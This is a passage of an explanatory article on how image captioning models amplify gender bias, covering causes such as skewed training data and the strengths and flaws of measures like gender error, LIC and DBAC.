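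The same study counted how often gender words appeared with particular objects. Among captions that mention a person and a motorcycle, 40 per cent of those written by humans used a male word, compared with 81 per cent of the model's. For umbrellas, the share using a female word was 40 per cent in human captions and 64 per cent in the model's. The totals include captions with only gender-neutral words. The model got the gender wrong in only 8.3 per cent of motorcycle images, so calling women "man" can explain only a small part of the 41-point rise. Most of it probably came from writing "man" where many annotators had written "person" or "rider".

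Kitchens are a useful test of whether models exaggerate the stereotype or the majority in the data, because COCO shows slightly fewer women than men in them. Women's share fell from about 49 per cent in the data to 37 per cent in the model's captions. For cooking in imSitu, where women were the majority, their share rose. Models that favour the more common word would produce both results. The kitchen result could also reflect the model's general preference for "man", which it showed even when the researchers had covered the person.

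Models amplify common phrasings as well as associations between gender and objects. Bhargava looked at captions that mention one man and one woman. In the training data, about half of them used "a man and a woman" or a close variant, which gives both people the same activity. A trained model used such a phrase in 89 of 95 captions. In two of the other six, it described the man and woman separately but gave them the wrong roles. It wrote that the woman was holding an umbrella when the man was, and it put the man at the front of a motorcycle that the woman was riding.

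### Tests that break the usual pairings

An ordinary test set contains the same associations as the training set, so a model that guesses from the scene will usually be right. To remove this advantage, Tang, Du and colleagues (2021) built two versions of COCO, together called COCO-GB, in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*. Both use images of one person, with gender labels taken from the captions. Three evaluators checked 400 of the labels and agreed with 92 per cent of those for women and 95 per cent of those for men. Most of the remaining labels were for images in which the person's gender was unclear.

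COCO-GB V1 changes only the test and keeps the usual training images, so developers can test an existing model without retraining it. The new test shows 500 women and 500 men, chosen so that each kind of object appears about equally often with both. On average, men's share of the people pictured with an object falls from 65 to 52 per cent. V2 redistributes both the training and test images so that pairings rare in training, such as a woman with a skateboard, are common in the test.

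Across the models in the study, the average gender error rose from 7.7 per cent on the ordinary test to 12.1 per cent on V1, where it averaged 16.7 per cent for women and 7.7 per cent for men. The ordinary test can be misleading. A model called AdapAtt had the second-lowest error on it, at 5.5 per cent, but its error on V1 was 15.3 per cent, and it gave the wrong gender for 26.8 per cent of women and 3.8 per cent of men. On V2, the study's baseline model gave the wrong gender for 28.3 per cent of women and 4.9 per cent of men.

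Tang and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to the image. Gender words usually come second in a caption, after "a" or "the", and those words favour neither gender. The earlier words therefore can't explain the errors, but a language prior that favours "man" regardless of the image still could.

### Why balanced numbers barely help

Burns and colleagues repeated images of women in the training data until there were as many women as men, but this did little to reduce errors. The error rate on the ordinary test was 12.85 per cent with balancing and 12.83 per cent without, and the error rate for women fell from 34.1 to 33.8 per cent.

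They suggest that the pairings between gender and objects were still unbalanced. Suppose a dataset has three times as many images of men as of women overall, and its snowboard images show 90 men and 10 women (invented numbers). Showing every image of a woman three times balances the dataset overall, but the snowboard images still show 30 women to 90 men. "Man" is still the likelier word for a rider whose gender isn't visible. In COCO's kitchen images, the same step would raise the ratio from 95 women per 100 men to 285 per 100. "Woman" would become the likelier guess there, and the errors would shift to mislabeling men.

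When Tang and colleagues balanced their baseline model's training with 4,000 images of each gender, errors fell for women but rose by more for men. On V1, the error rate went from 25.1 to 24.3 per cent for women and from 4.4 to 7.4 per cent for men. On V2, it fell by 2.8 points for women and rose by 6.6 for men. Both teams gave balanced data to models that had already learned from unbalanced captions, which may be one reason why so little changed for women.

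In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) selected images so that each labelled object in COCO, and each activity in imSitu, appeared almost equally often with men and women. They then trained models to recognise the objects or activities, but not gender. They measured amplification as how much better a second network could guess gender from the model's output than from human labels, after adding random mistakes to the labels to make them as inaccurate as the model. After balancing, amplification rose from 9.9 to 10.4 points for COCO and from 20.5 to 21.6 for imSitu.

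One explanation is that researchers can't balance a dataset for things it doesn't label. COCO labels only 80 kinds of object. If cooking scenes often include children, and the dataset has no label for them, a model can learn to associate children with cooking. Children appear more often with women across the dataset, so the model will then predict cooking more often for women, even if equal numbers of women and men cook in the training images.

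Even when a category is balanced, a model can learn a skewed association if the images outside it are unbalanced. Burns and colleagues cite an image classifier that treated a Black person as a sign of basketball, although Black and white people appeared about equally often in the basketball images. White people were far more common in the rest of the data. If half the basketball pictures but only a tenth of the others show a Black person (again invented numbers), seeing a Black person makes basketball more likely. Perfectly balanced data would have to be balanced across every combination of people, objects and settings, which Burns and colleagues consider infeasible.

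In Wang and colleagues' experiments, balancing did make the COCO model's output less gendered. The second network guessed gender correctly from that output 70.5 per cent of the time before balancing and 63.2 per cent afterwards, where chance would give 50. But the labels had become less gendered too, and the gap between output and labels stayed the same. Balancing also cut the COCO training set from about 22,800 images to 6,200 and made the model much less accurate, so the comparison mixes the effect of balance with that of having less data.

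### Training conditions that change the size of the effect

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) varied such conditions one at a time. They used small pictures of clothes, animals and objects, sorted at random into a positive and a negative class. They created two artificial groups by inverting some of the pictures, a change that a network can detect easily, and controlled how often inverted pictures appeared in each class. There was no amplification when inversion and class were unrelated. Amplification generally grew as the link became stronger, then disappeared when inversion completely revealed the class, because there was nothing left to exaggerate.

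The researchers blended an image of the class with an image of the group and varied how strongly each showed. When the class image was clearer, the network understated the association. As the group image became dominant, the network began to exaggerate it. When a captioning model chooses a gender word, the person corresponds to the class image and the umbrella to the group image. One would therefore expect the most exaggeration when the person is small, distant or covered and appears next to a large, obvious object.

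This also helps explain why amplification was strongest early in training, when the networks had learned the easy signal but not yet the harder one. When the researchers made the easy signal the one to predict, the early networks understated the association instead. Amplification was highest in very small networks, lowest in medium ones, and somewhat higher again in large ones. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also reduced it, apparently because the networks had not learned the association well enough to exaggerate it.

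The setting with the best accuracy did not always have the least amplification. With weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, amplification was lowest at nearly three times the strength that was best for accuracy. Hall and colleagues studied only two classes and two artificial groups, so their results suggest what to look for in a captioning model but not how large the effects will be.

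Tang and colleagues' results suggest that the training objective also matters. They compared four captioning models before and after training that directly rewards overlap with human captions. Overlap scores rose by about 6 per cent on average. In three of the models, the gender error for women rose by an average of 5.1 points; in the fourth, it fell for women and rose for men. All four models used fewer neutral words afterwards, as one would expect if a guessed "man" matches the annotators' wording more often than "person" does.

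Larger models do not reliably fix the problem. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images with text, whose image encoders are often used in captioning systems. In one test, the models classified cars pasted onto misleading backgrounds beside misleading objects, such as a country car on a city street with a traffic light. Each model was scored on the combination of car, background and object that it classified least accurately. Model size barely correlated with that score (0.05), although it correlated strongly with ordinary recognition accuracy (0.68). The amount of training data did correlate with the worst-case score (0.41).

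Data selection also seemed to matter. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7 per cent on their worst combination, against 54.1 per cent for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the models in the two groups also differed in design. The test measures resistance to misleading scenes, not amplification itself, but a model misled by a traffic light when it classifies a car may well be misled by a snowboard when it describes a rider.

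The later stages of training can also weaken a model's use of the image. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) tracked LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model, as it learned to follow instructions. Its predictions improved by almost the same amount with the image as with the text alone, so most of the gain came from the text. During later training on preferred answers, its predictions improved more with the text alone than with the image. The experiment did not look at gender words, but if the same thing happens with them, a model may fall back on the more likely word even when the person's gender is visible in the photograph.

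## How bias amplification in captions is measured

Most studies of image captioning would not detect amplification, because they only score how closely a caption matches one written by a person. Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, reviewed 314 papers and counted 71 automatic measures. The vast majority of the papers relied on the same five, all of which compare a caption's words or content with human captions. A caption that says "man" instead of "woman" but gets everything else right loses little on these measures. Researchers have therefore built separate measures for gender, but a model can have the best score on one and nearly the worst on another.

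### Gender error and gender ratio

Burns and colleagues used the simplest measure, the share of captions that name the wrong gender:

$$\text{gender error}=\frac{\text{captions with the wrong gender}}{\text{all captions scored}}$$

Suppose a test has 25 photographs of women and 75 of men. A model writes "man" for eight of the women, "woman" for two of the men and "person" for 20 people. Its gender error rate is 10 per cent across all captions, or 12.5 per cent if only the 80 gendered captions count. Across all captions, the rate is 32 per cent for women but under 3 per cent for men.

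Burns and colleagues expressed such gaps in one number, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the shares of right, wrong and neutral captions for women and those for men. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Their base model scored 0.121. A model that misnamed half the women and half the men would score 0, so the divergence is useful only alongside the error rates.

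The gender ratio is the number of captions with a female word divided by the number with a male word. Researchers compare it with the same ratio in human captions. Errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a test set shows 25 women and 75 men, and a model calls ten of the women "man" and ten of the men "woman", its ratio is correct although a fifth of its captions are wrong. A model can also distort the ratio without making errors, for example by writing "person" for 15 of the women and naming everyone else's gender correctly.

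Neither measure penalises a model for writing "person" when gender is obvious, if it does so equally for women and men. Burns and colleagues tried to correct for this with a three-way test. They labelled a photograph "man" or "woman" only if a minimum number of its five annotators had mentioned that gender, and "neutral" otherwise. With a minimum of one, the model that almost always named a gender did best, but with a minimum of three, a more cautious model did better.

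An error rate also doesn't show whether the mistakes follow a stereotype. The eight women called "man" might all be on snowboards, or they might be scattered across unrelated scenes.

### Counting genders and objects together

Zhao and colleagues measured the stereotype directly by counting how often each object appears with each gender. If $c(o,g)$ is the number of images that contain object $o$ and gender $g$, that gender's share of the object's images is

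$$b(o,g)=\frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'}c(o,g')}$$

They calculated this share from the training labels, $b^*$, and again from the model's predictions for new images, $\tilde b$. The mean amplification is the average change:

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o:\,b^*(o,g)>1/|G|}\left[\tilde b(o,g)-b^*(o,g)\right]$$

Here $|O|$ is the number of objects and $|G|$ the number of genders. With two genders, the sum covers only pairs where the gender has more than half of the object's training images. In the umbrella example, women's share rose from 0.70 to 0.85, an amplification of 0.15. If men's share of frisbee images fell from 0.60 to 0.55 in the same data, the mean over the two objects would be 0.05.

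The measure is easy to apply because nobody has to label the new images. But it is reliable only if they contain the same mix of people and objects as the training images. For the women's snowboarding club mentioned earlier, the bias score would be lower only because few men are in the photographs, even if the model called several of the women "man".

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found further problems, including that the score depends on which mistakes a model makes. Suppose 40 of the 50 women and 10 of the 50 men in a dataset's images are holding umbrellas. One model misses the umbrellas of all ten men but is otherwise correct, so women's share of the umbrella images rises from 0.8 to 1, an amplification of 0.2. Another labels all 50 women as holding umbrellas and is correct about the men, so women's share rises to only 50 out of 60, an amplification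 of 0.033. Both models made ten mistakes that strengthen the association between women and umbrellas.

The formula can also link an object to the wrong gender. In COCO, 56 per cent of the images with an oven show a man, so the formula associates ovens with men. But men appear in about 71 per cent of all the images, so an image with an oven is more likely than average to show a woman. The model of Zhao and colleagues lowered men's share of oven images by ten percentage points. The formula counted this change as a reduction in bias, even though it exaggerated the link between women and ovens.

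The same model predicted "man" too often overall, which can account for almost all of the average amplification in COCO. It predicted "man" for 75.6 per cent of images, when 71.2 per cent showed men. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off between the two labels until the predicted and actual totals matched, mean amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Predictions for individual objects may still have shifted in opposite directions.

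### Which prediction went wrong

Zhao and colleagues reported that men's share of keyboard images rose from 0.70 in training to 0.83 in the predictions. The model could have predicted "man" too often when there was a keyboard, or "keyboard" too often when there was a man. Wang and Russakovsky separate the two by holding one of the true labels fixed:

$$\Delta_{\text{object}\to\text{gender}}=P(\hat g\mid o)-P(g\mid o)$$

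$$\Delta_{\text{gender}\to\text{object}}=P(\hat o\mid g)-P(o\mid g)$$

The hat marks a model's prediction. Among images that contained a keyboard, the model predicted a man in 78 per cent, above the expected 70 per cent. Among images of men, it predicted a keyboard in 0.20 per cent, below the expected 0.32 per cent. The bias amplification therefore came from the model's gender predictions.

To get one score for each direction, they average these differences over all pairs of gender and object:

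$$\text{BiasAmp}_{\rightarrow}=\frac{1}{|G||O|}\sum_{g,o}\left[y_{go}\Delta_{go}-(1-y_{go})\Delta_{go}\right]$$

The indicator $y_{go}$ is 1 if the gender and object appear together more often than chance would predict, that is, if $P(g,o)>P(g)P(o)$, and 0 otherwise. This corrects the oven problem. It also counts a fall as amplification when the pair was already rarer than chance would predict.

Suppose a set of 80 photographs shows 40 women and 40 men, and 30 of the women and 10 of the men are painting. A model recognises all 40 painters but labels 35 of them women. Among painters, the share of women rises from 0.75 in the photographs to 0.875 in the model's labels, and the share of men falls from 0.25 to 0.125. Both changes exaggerate the association between women and painting, so the object-to-gender score is 0.125. The gender-to-object score is 0 because every prediction about painting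 was correct.

This measure requires true gender and object labels for the test images, and it does not work on balanced data. If a gender and an object are unrelated in the data, $y_{go}$ is 0 for both women and men. A model that raises women's share by ten points and lowers men's by ten then scores zero, because the two changes cancel. *DPA* (2024) argues that no earlier measure could report direction and also distinguish an increase from a decrease in balanced data, and proposes one that can do both.

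However, both *DPA* and Wang and Russakovsky's measure use labels for gender and objects, which leave out other parts of a caption. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, selected human captions from COCO in which beds, frisbees and umbrellas appeared equally often with men and women, but varied how unevenly the verbs were split by gender. In the most extreme version, 45 of the 50 captions about a man and a bed had him lying down and five had him sitting, with the numbers reversed for women. Both measures gave 0.5, their value for no bias, in every version.

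### Leakage and LIC

Leakage is how well a classifier guesses a person's gender from a caption after researchers have removed the explicit gender words. Because the classifier is trained on whole captions, it can pick up differences in verbs. In *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) turned leakage into a measure of bias amplification called LIC.

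The procedure begins by masking. In "a man sitting in front of his laptop computer", the same blank replaces "man" and "his". Next comes vocabulary alignment. People use more varied words than captioning models, and a classifier could exploit the rarer ones, so a placeholder replaces every word in the human captions that the model never uses. The researchers then train one classifier on the human captions and another on the model's captions. Each learns to predict the gender label of the photograph, and they score each on captions it has not encountered before:

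$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\mathbb{1}[\hat g_i=g_i],\qquad \text{LIC}=L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{human}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct gender, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if its guess $\hat g_i$ is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the classifier for human captions assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 to the correct gender on four captions. The last guess is wrong and counts as zero, so $L_{\text{human}}$ is 2.0 divided by 4, or 0.50. If the probabilities from the classifier for the model's captions are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, $L_{\text{model}}$ is 0.55. The difference is 0.05, or 5 on the 100-point scale that researchers normally use. A positive score means that gender is easier to guess from the model's captions than from the human ones.

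Hirota and colleagues tested nine captioning models on COCO, and all nine amplified gender bias. In the table, NIC is the *Show and Tell* design, and NIC+ and NIC+Equalizer are versions of it from Burns and colleagues. The last two columns differ only in the classifier's language network. One uses an LSTM, and the other uses BERT, a larger network already trained on other text.

| Model | Gender error (%) | Co-occurrence amplification | LIC with LSTM | LIC with BERT |
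|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 14.3 | 4.25 | 3.7 | −0.8 |
| SAT | 7.3 | 1.14 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| NIC+ | 12.9 | 6.07 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Att2in | 4.1 | 0.32 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| FC | 10.1 | 4.01 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| Transformer | 3.6 | 1.22 | 8.7 | 5.9 |
| UpDn | 3.7 | 2.78 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| OSCAR | 1.4 | 1.52 | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| NIC+Equalizer | 7.7 | 5.08 | 11.8 | 7.3 |

OSCAR had the lowest gender error, at 1.4 per cent, but the second-highest LIC, at 9.2. NIC had the highest error and the lowest LIC. Across the nine models, the two scores have a correlation of about −0.5. This could be chance with so few models, but it gives no sign that the scores measure the same thing.

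LIC and gender error measure different parts of the caption. Gender error depends only on the gender word, which LIC masks. If a model writes "a man riding a snowboard" about a woman, its masked caption is identical to the correct one. LIC can therefore miss the error this subject began with, unless the wrong gender word also changed what the model wrote next. OSCAR, meanwhile, can get almost every gender right and still describe women and men in more distinct terms than people do. For this reason, Hirota and colleagues argue that getting the gender right is not enough and that a measure should cover the whole caption. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) reports both LIC and gender error.

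A model can also get a low LIC because its captions are vague or inaccurate. If a model wrote "a person standing in a room" for every photograph, no classifier could guess gender from its captions, and LIC would be negative. Smaller errors can have a similar effect. A model that confuses tennis rackets with umbrellas removes some of the association between rackets and men that a correct caption would preserve. This may partly explain why NIC, one of the oldest designs, scores so well.

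Vocabulary alignment also affects the result. Suppose the human captions include "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper", and the model uses neither noun. LIC replaces both nouns with the same placeholder, so the two phrases become identical and the human captions look less gendered than they are. Nair and colleagues instead substituted the nearest word in the model's vocabulary, such as "wheel" for "tire". Averaged over 13 models, the leakage score for human captions rose from 0.669 to 0.697 or 0.711, depending on how they chose the nearest word. Since LIC subtracts the human score, this increase of about three or four points on the scale of 100 would cancel out the lowest LIC in the table.

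### A woman with a knife

LIC does not measure the direction of bias amplification. In an example from Nair and colleagues, a model writes the caption "a woman is holding a knife". The model may have recognised the knife and written "woman" because knives appear with women in its training data, or it may have recognised the woman and added a knife that was not there. The remedy for the first mistake is more training images of men with knives, and the remedy for the second is more images of women with other objects. Nair and colleagues designed DBAC (Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning) to distinguish the two while still using the whole caption.

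The gender-to-object direction begins like LIC, with a classifier that guesses gender from masked captions. Call its performance $Q$. It approximates $P(g\mid s)$, the probability of a gender given a masked caption $s$, but the gender-to-object direction needs the reverse, $P(s\mid g)$. Bayes' theorem converts one into the other by multiplying by $P(s)/P(g)$. The probability of a whole sentence is not well defined, so DBAC uses $P(o)$ instead, the frequency of the object's name in the captions:

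$$\omega_{\text{gender}\to\text{object}}=Q\cdot\frac{P(o)}{P(g)}\approx P(o\mid g)$$

The researchers calculate $\omega_M$ for the model's captions and $\omega_H$ for the human ones. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

$$\text{DBAC}=\frac{\omega_M-\omega_H}{\omega_M+\omega_H}$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and positive values mean bias amplification. The object-to-gender calculation masks the objects, turning "a man with a guitar" into "a man with a blank", and swaps the roles of gender and object.

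Suppose the object is a knife and the gender is "woman". The classifier scores 0.40 on human captions and 0.44 on the model's, and "woman" appears in 25 per cent of the human captions and 30 per cent of the model's. The frequency of knives in the photographs is the same for both and cancels out. The score is then

$$\frac{0.44\times0.30-0.40\times0.25}{0.44\times0.30+0.40\times0.25}\approx0.14$$

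Nair and colleagues compared captions from 13 models with the human captions in COCO. Eight models over-predicted gender from objects, and NIC scored highest, at 27 on a scale of 100. None over-predicted objects from gender, with scores ranging from −9 to −76. They conclude that developers should focus on how models infer gender from objects, as in the snowboarder example.

Three of the 13 models (LLaVA, BakLLaVA and Florence) did not learn from COCO's captions, so their scores compare them with human captions in general and do not strictly measure amplification. All three had negative object-to-gender scores, which means that eight of the ten models trained on COCO had positive ones. The signs of the BLIP and Att2In scores differ between two of the paper's tables, but eight models have positive scores with either set of signs.

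The gender-to-object result is harder to trust because it approximates $P(s)$ with $P(o)$, which assumes that only the object in a caption matters. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the score will be too high or too low if other words carry bias. The formula also depends on how often a model mentions objects. If a model's captions were as easy to classify as human ones but mentioned knives half as often, in 2 per cent of captions instead of 4, its score would be −0.33, even if it left out knives equally for women and men. In Wang and Russakovsky's formula, the drops for the two genders would partly offset each other. Some of DBAC's large negative scores may therefore come from captions that name fewer objects.

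When Hirota and colleagues applied Wang and Russakovsky's measure to nine captioning models, all nine had positive scores in both directions, from gender to object and from object to gender. At least eight of those models are among the 13 that had negative DBAC scores from gender to object. Both measures show some amplification from objects to gender, but their results conflict on whether there is any from gender to objects.

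### The dispute over encoders

LIC and DBAC both depend on a text encoder, the part of the classifier that turns a caption into numbers. Hirota and colleagues consider LIC robust because the LSTM and BERT versions agree on which models are best and worst. In the table, both versions give NIC the lowest score and NIC+Equalizer the highest, and their scores have a correlation of 0.92. Baratov, Yüksel and colleagues (2023) tested the paper's reproducibility by running the original code without changes. They obtained similar results and supported the claim of robustness, but because they used the same code, their study mainly confirms that the published numbers are repeatable.

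Even when the ranking is steady, the scores depend on the encoder. Using BERT instead of an LSTM cuts the average LIC from 7.9 to 3.1. NIC drops from 3.7 to −0.8, so it amplifies bias when measured with the LSTM but slightly reduces it when measured with BERT. *ImageCaptioner2* (Bakr, Sun and colleagues, 2023) points out this change of sign and a shift in the order in the middle of the table. The Transformer model does better than UpDn with the LSTM but worse with BERT.

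Bakr and colleagues also question LIC's scoring rule. If the classifier gives the correct gender a probability of 0.51, LIC counts 0.51, but at 0.49 it counts zero, even though the caption reveals almost nothing about gender in either case. They compared three rules using the same trained classifier. When they counted only whether each guess was right, eight of the nine models appeared to reduce bias. All nine amplified it under LIC's rule and under their own rule, which counts only the probability.

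Their alternative measure also gives the classifier the image, with the person hidden, and its results changed less when they used a different classifier. To compare the measures with human judgement, Bakr and colleagues had the nine models caption 1,000 artificial images in which the person's gender could not be recognised, then asked people to guess gender from the captions. Their measure correlated at 0.80 with those judgements, compared with 0.54 for LIC. But that test mostly detects gender words that the image doesn't support, and both measures mask those words. Nair and colleagues object that a background can reveal gender even with the person hidden, so the measure mixes bias in the images with bias in the captions.

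Nair and colleagues tried LIC with six encoders that they trained on COCO captions. Each of the 13 models received at least one positive and one negative score, although many were close to zero. Even with an LSTM encoder, OSCAR scored −0.9, compared with 9.2 in the study by Hirota and colleagues. The two studies aligned the vocabularies differently, which may explain part of the gap. With two other encoders, every model scored within 0.3 points of zero. That could mean that human and model captions reveal gender equally, or that the classifiers learned too little to detect a difference. Publishing $L_{\text{model}}$ and $L_{\text{human}}$ separately would help distinguish these explanations.

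To compare the stability of LIC and DBAC, Nair and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each model's scores by their mean. By this statistic, DBAC varied 84 per cent less than LIC on average. But the statistic becomes very large when the mean is near zero, as it often is for LIC. For OSCAR, it is 32.5 for LIC and 0.20 for DBAC, although the standard deviations are similar, at about 2.0 and 2.5 points on a scale of 100. Most of the difference for OSCAR therefore comes from dividing by a number close to zero. The similar standard deviations don't show that the measures are equally stable, because the two scales are not equivalent.

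The sign of a DBAC score can depend on the encoder. Nair and colleagues repeated the object-to-gender test with four encoders that other developers had pretrained on large amounts of text, and analysed them separately from the six trained on COCO captions. All 13 captioning models kept the same sign within each group of encoders, but six changed sign between groups. LLaVA, for example, scored between −7 and −13 with the first group and between +6 and +10 with the second. Florence and BakLLaVA also went from negative to positive, while FC went from positive to slightly negative. The paper's advice that users can choose any encoder therefore does not hold for the sign of the score, which is basic information for an auditor.

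LIC and DBAC are safer for comparing models, using the same encoder to score each one, than for deciding whether a single model amplifies bias. The claim that all nine models amplify gender bias holds when LIC uses an LSTM encoder, but not with every encoder.

### What an auditor can learn from each measure

| Measure | What it requires | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender error | A gender label for each photograph | How often captions misname women and men | Bias in the rest of the caption; needless use of "person" |
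| Gender ratio | Human captions for comparison | A general excess of male or female words | Errors that cancel out |
| Co-occurrence | Gender and object counts from the training data | Which pairings have become stronger | Whether the gender or the object was wrong |
| Directional amplification | True gender and object labels for the test images | Which of the two predictions to correct | Differences in verbs and phrasing |
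| LIC | Human captions, gender labels and trained classifiers | Whether the wording differs by gender more than in human captions | Wrong gender words; direction |
| DBAC | The same, plus object labels | A rough direction that takes wording into account | A sign that holds across encoders |

An auditor concerned that blind users will hear the wrong gender should start with gender error, reported separately for women and men. The other measures help find the cause or detect stereotypes elsewhere in the caption. None of them shows whether the model based a correct "man" on the person's appearance or on context such as a snowboard.

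Every amplification score also depends on what the auditor compares the model with. Wang and Russakovsky tested which pronouns FitBERT, a language model that fills in missing words, linked to occupations. The same outputs gave an occupation-to-pronoun score of 0.137 when compared with an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 when compared with English Wikipedia, and −0.125 when compared with US employment figures. Auditors of current vision-language models face the same problem, because they often can't obtain the text the models learned from and have to choose a substitute, such as COCO.

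A score of zero means only that the model matches the comparison data. If annotators wrote "man" for riders whose gender nobody could see, a model that copied them exactly would score zero. Wang and Russakovsky therefore recommend these measures only where the labels are known to be right and matching them is desirable. It is doubtful that many of the gender words in COCO meet those conditions.

Chance also affects amplification scores. Wang and Russakovsky trained three image networks five times each to classify photographs of faces. The networks' accuracy ranking stayed the same, but their amplification scores varied so much between runs that the researchers could not say which design was fairer. They also surveyed 48 recent papers on fairness and found that 25 gave no error bars. An auditor usually can't retrain a commercial captioning system, but can still estimate part of the uncertainty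 by recalculating the score on many random resamples of the test photographs.

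## What models do when the person's gender cannot be seen

If a captioning model still writes "man" when the person in a photograph is hidden, it must be relying on the scene or on its prior. Comparing different scenes helps to distinguish the two. A model that relies on the scene will write "woman" more often for a hidden person with an umbrella than for one with a snowboard, while a model that relies only on its prior will favour the same word for both.

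Researchers can hide a person's gender by blanking out the person in an ordinary photograph. They still know which gender the annotators saw, but the blank shape makes the picture unlike the model's training images. They can instead use pictures in which gender doesn't show, such as a firefighter in full gear. These look natural but have no correct answer, so researchers can only count how often a model names a gender and which one.

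### Two masking tests that seem to disagree

Hirota and colleagues covered parts of COCO photographs and had two models caption what was left. They hid the person, the object most strongly associated with one gender, or both. They then measured leakage, which is how well a classifier can guess the person's gender from a caption with its gender words removed. A score of 25 means no bias. The test has equal numbers of women and men, so a classifier that has learned nothing is right half the time and gives each guess a probability of 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 0.25, or 25 on this scale.

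| What the model could see | Leakage, SAT | Leakage, OSCAR |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| Everything except the object | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| Everything except the person | 39.1 | 39.7 |
| Neither the person nor the object | 37.2 | 39.0 |

Hiding the object made little difference, but the researchers hid only one kind of object per image. If they covered a bicycle, for example, the road would still be visible. Hiding the person reduced leakage much more. With both hidden, OSCAR's captions still scored 14 points above 25, about 60 per cent of the original excess. Hirota and colleagues concluded that the language model produces a large part of the bias.

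Nair and colleagues covered more and more of the people in COCO images and had another model, BLIP, write the captions. They scored the captions with LIC, which subtracts the leakage of human captions from that of the model's captions, and with the object-to-gender version of DBAC, which measures how strongly a model associates gender with objects.

| What the researchers covered | Object-to-gender score (DBAC) | LIC |
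|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.98 | 11.26 |
| Part of the person | 17.32 | 8.95 |
| The person's whole outline | 28.75 | 10.78 |
| A rectangle around the person | 33.42 | 0.14 |

Hiding the person therefore reduced bias by one measure and more than tripled it by the other, for the same captions. The earlier umbrella example shows how this can happen. When everyone is clearly visible, a model writes "woman" for 70 per cent of the umbrella pictures, but when the people are hidden, it may write "woman" for all of them. The gender word then depends entirely on the object, so the object-to-gender score rises.

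Leakage, by contrast, depends on what the rest of the caption reveals about the actual person. A model that can't see the person has no basis for mentioning a long dress or a beard. Its caption still mentions the umbrella, a weaker clue, so leakage falls but stays above chance.

The rise in the object-to-gender score is more relevant to the snowboarder problem, because it suggests that BLIP relied more on objects to choose a gender when less of the person was visible. The finding doesn't depend on DBAC's text encoder, because Wang and Russakovsky's simpler object-to-gender measure also rose, from 0.41 to 1.08 on a scale of 100. Nair and colleagues also used heat maps to estimate the share of evidence for BLIP's gender prediction that lay outside the person. It rose from 67 to 75 per cent, but covering the person made some increase inevitable.

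### Where the remaining signal comes from

The leakage that remained in Hirota and colleagues' test is weak evidence about the language model. A language prior is the same for every picture, so it can make a model write "man" too often, but it contains no information about which of the hidden people were men. If the covered images of women didn't differ systematically from those of men, neither would the captions, and the classifier would be right only half the time, however biased the language model was. Accuracy above 50% has to come from something still visible in the images.

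In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to guess the gender label of COCO photographs after removing different parts of them. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen picture of a woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen picture of a man. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

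| What the classifier could use | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 93.4 |
| The image with the person's outline filled in | 79.6 |
| A list of the COCO objects present | 75.4 |
| The person's silhouette alone | 74.8 |
| The image with a rectangle over the person | 70.8 |
| The size and position of that rectangle alone | 58.0 |
| The average colour of the image | 58.0 |

Average colour probably helps because many COCO photographs of men are taken on grassy sports fields, while women more often appear close up. Women fill 18 per cent of the image on average and men 13 per cent, so the size of a blank rectangle covering the person is also a small clue to gender.

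For SAT, Hirota and colleagues covered people along their outlines, which left the silhouette visible. OSCAR receives separate features for different regions of an image, so for that model they deleted every region that overlapped the rectangle around the person by more than half. Regions with less overlap could still show part of the person, and the background remained visible in both tests. With BLIP, LIC was almost as high when the person's outline was filled in as when nothing was covered, but it fell to nearly zero when a rectangle covered the person, which suggests that such remaining traces of the person matter. The rectangle also hides whatever the person is holding, so the silhouette may not account for the whole drop.

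Some of the remaining 14 points may not reflect information about gender. Because the leakage score depends on the classifier's confidence, an overconfident classifier scores above 25 even if it is right only half the time. With an average confidence of 0.78, it would score 39. Human captions of the uncovered photographs also scored 39.3 in the comparison with OSCAR, so OSCAR's captions leaked about as much as ordinary human descriptions when the person and the object were hidden from the model.

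The language model could still contribute by turning a faint clue into gendered wording. A patch of grass might lead it to write "man" and then "in a baseball uniform", which makes the caption easier to classify. But the leakage measure excludes gender words, and counting those words gives better evidence of a language prior. As described earlier, Burns and colleagues covered people in the same way and found that even their corrected model wrote "man" almost twice as often as "woman". Asking a model to caption a blank image would test the prior more directly.

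### Faceless workers

Marin-Llobet and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate more than 800 pictures of people at work in 15 occupations. The people are faceless or obscured rather than blank shapes, and a human annotator discarded any picture with visible signs of gender. The researchers showed the pictures to four open vision-language models with seven or eight billion parameters.

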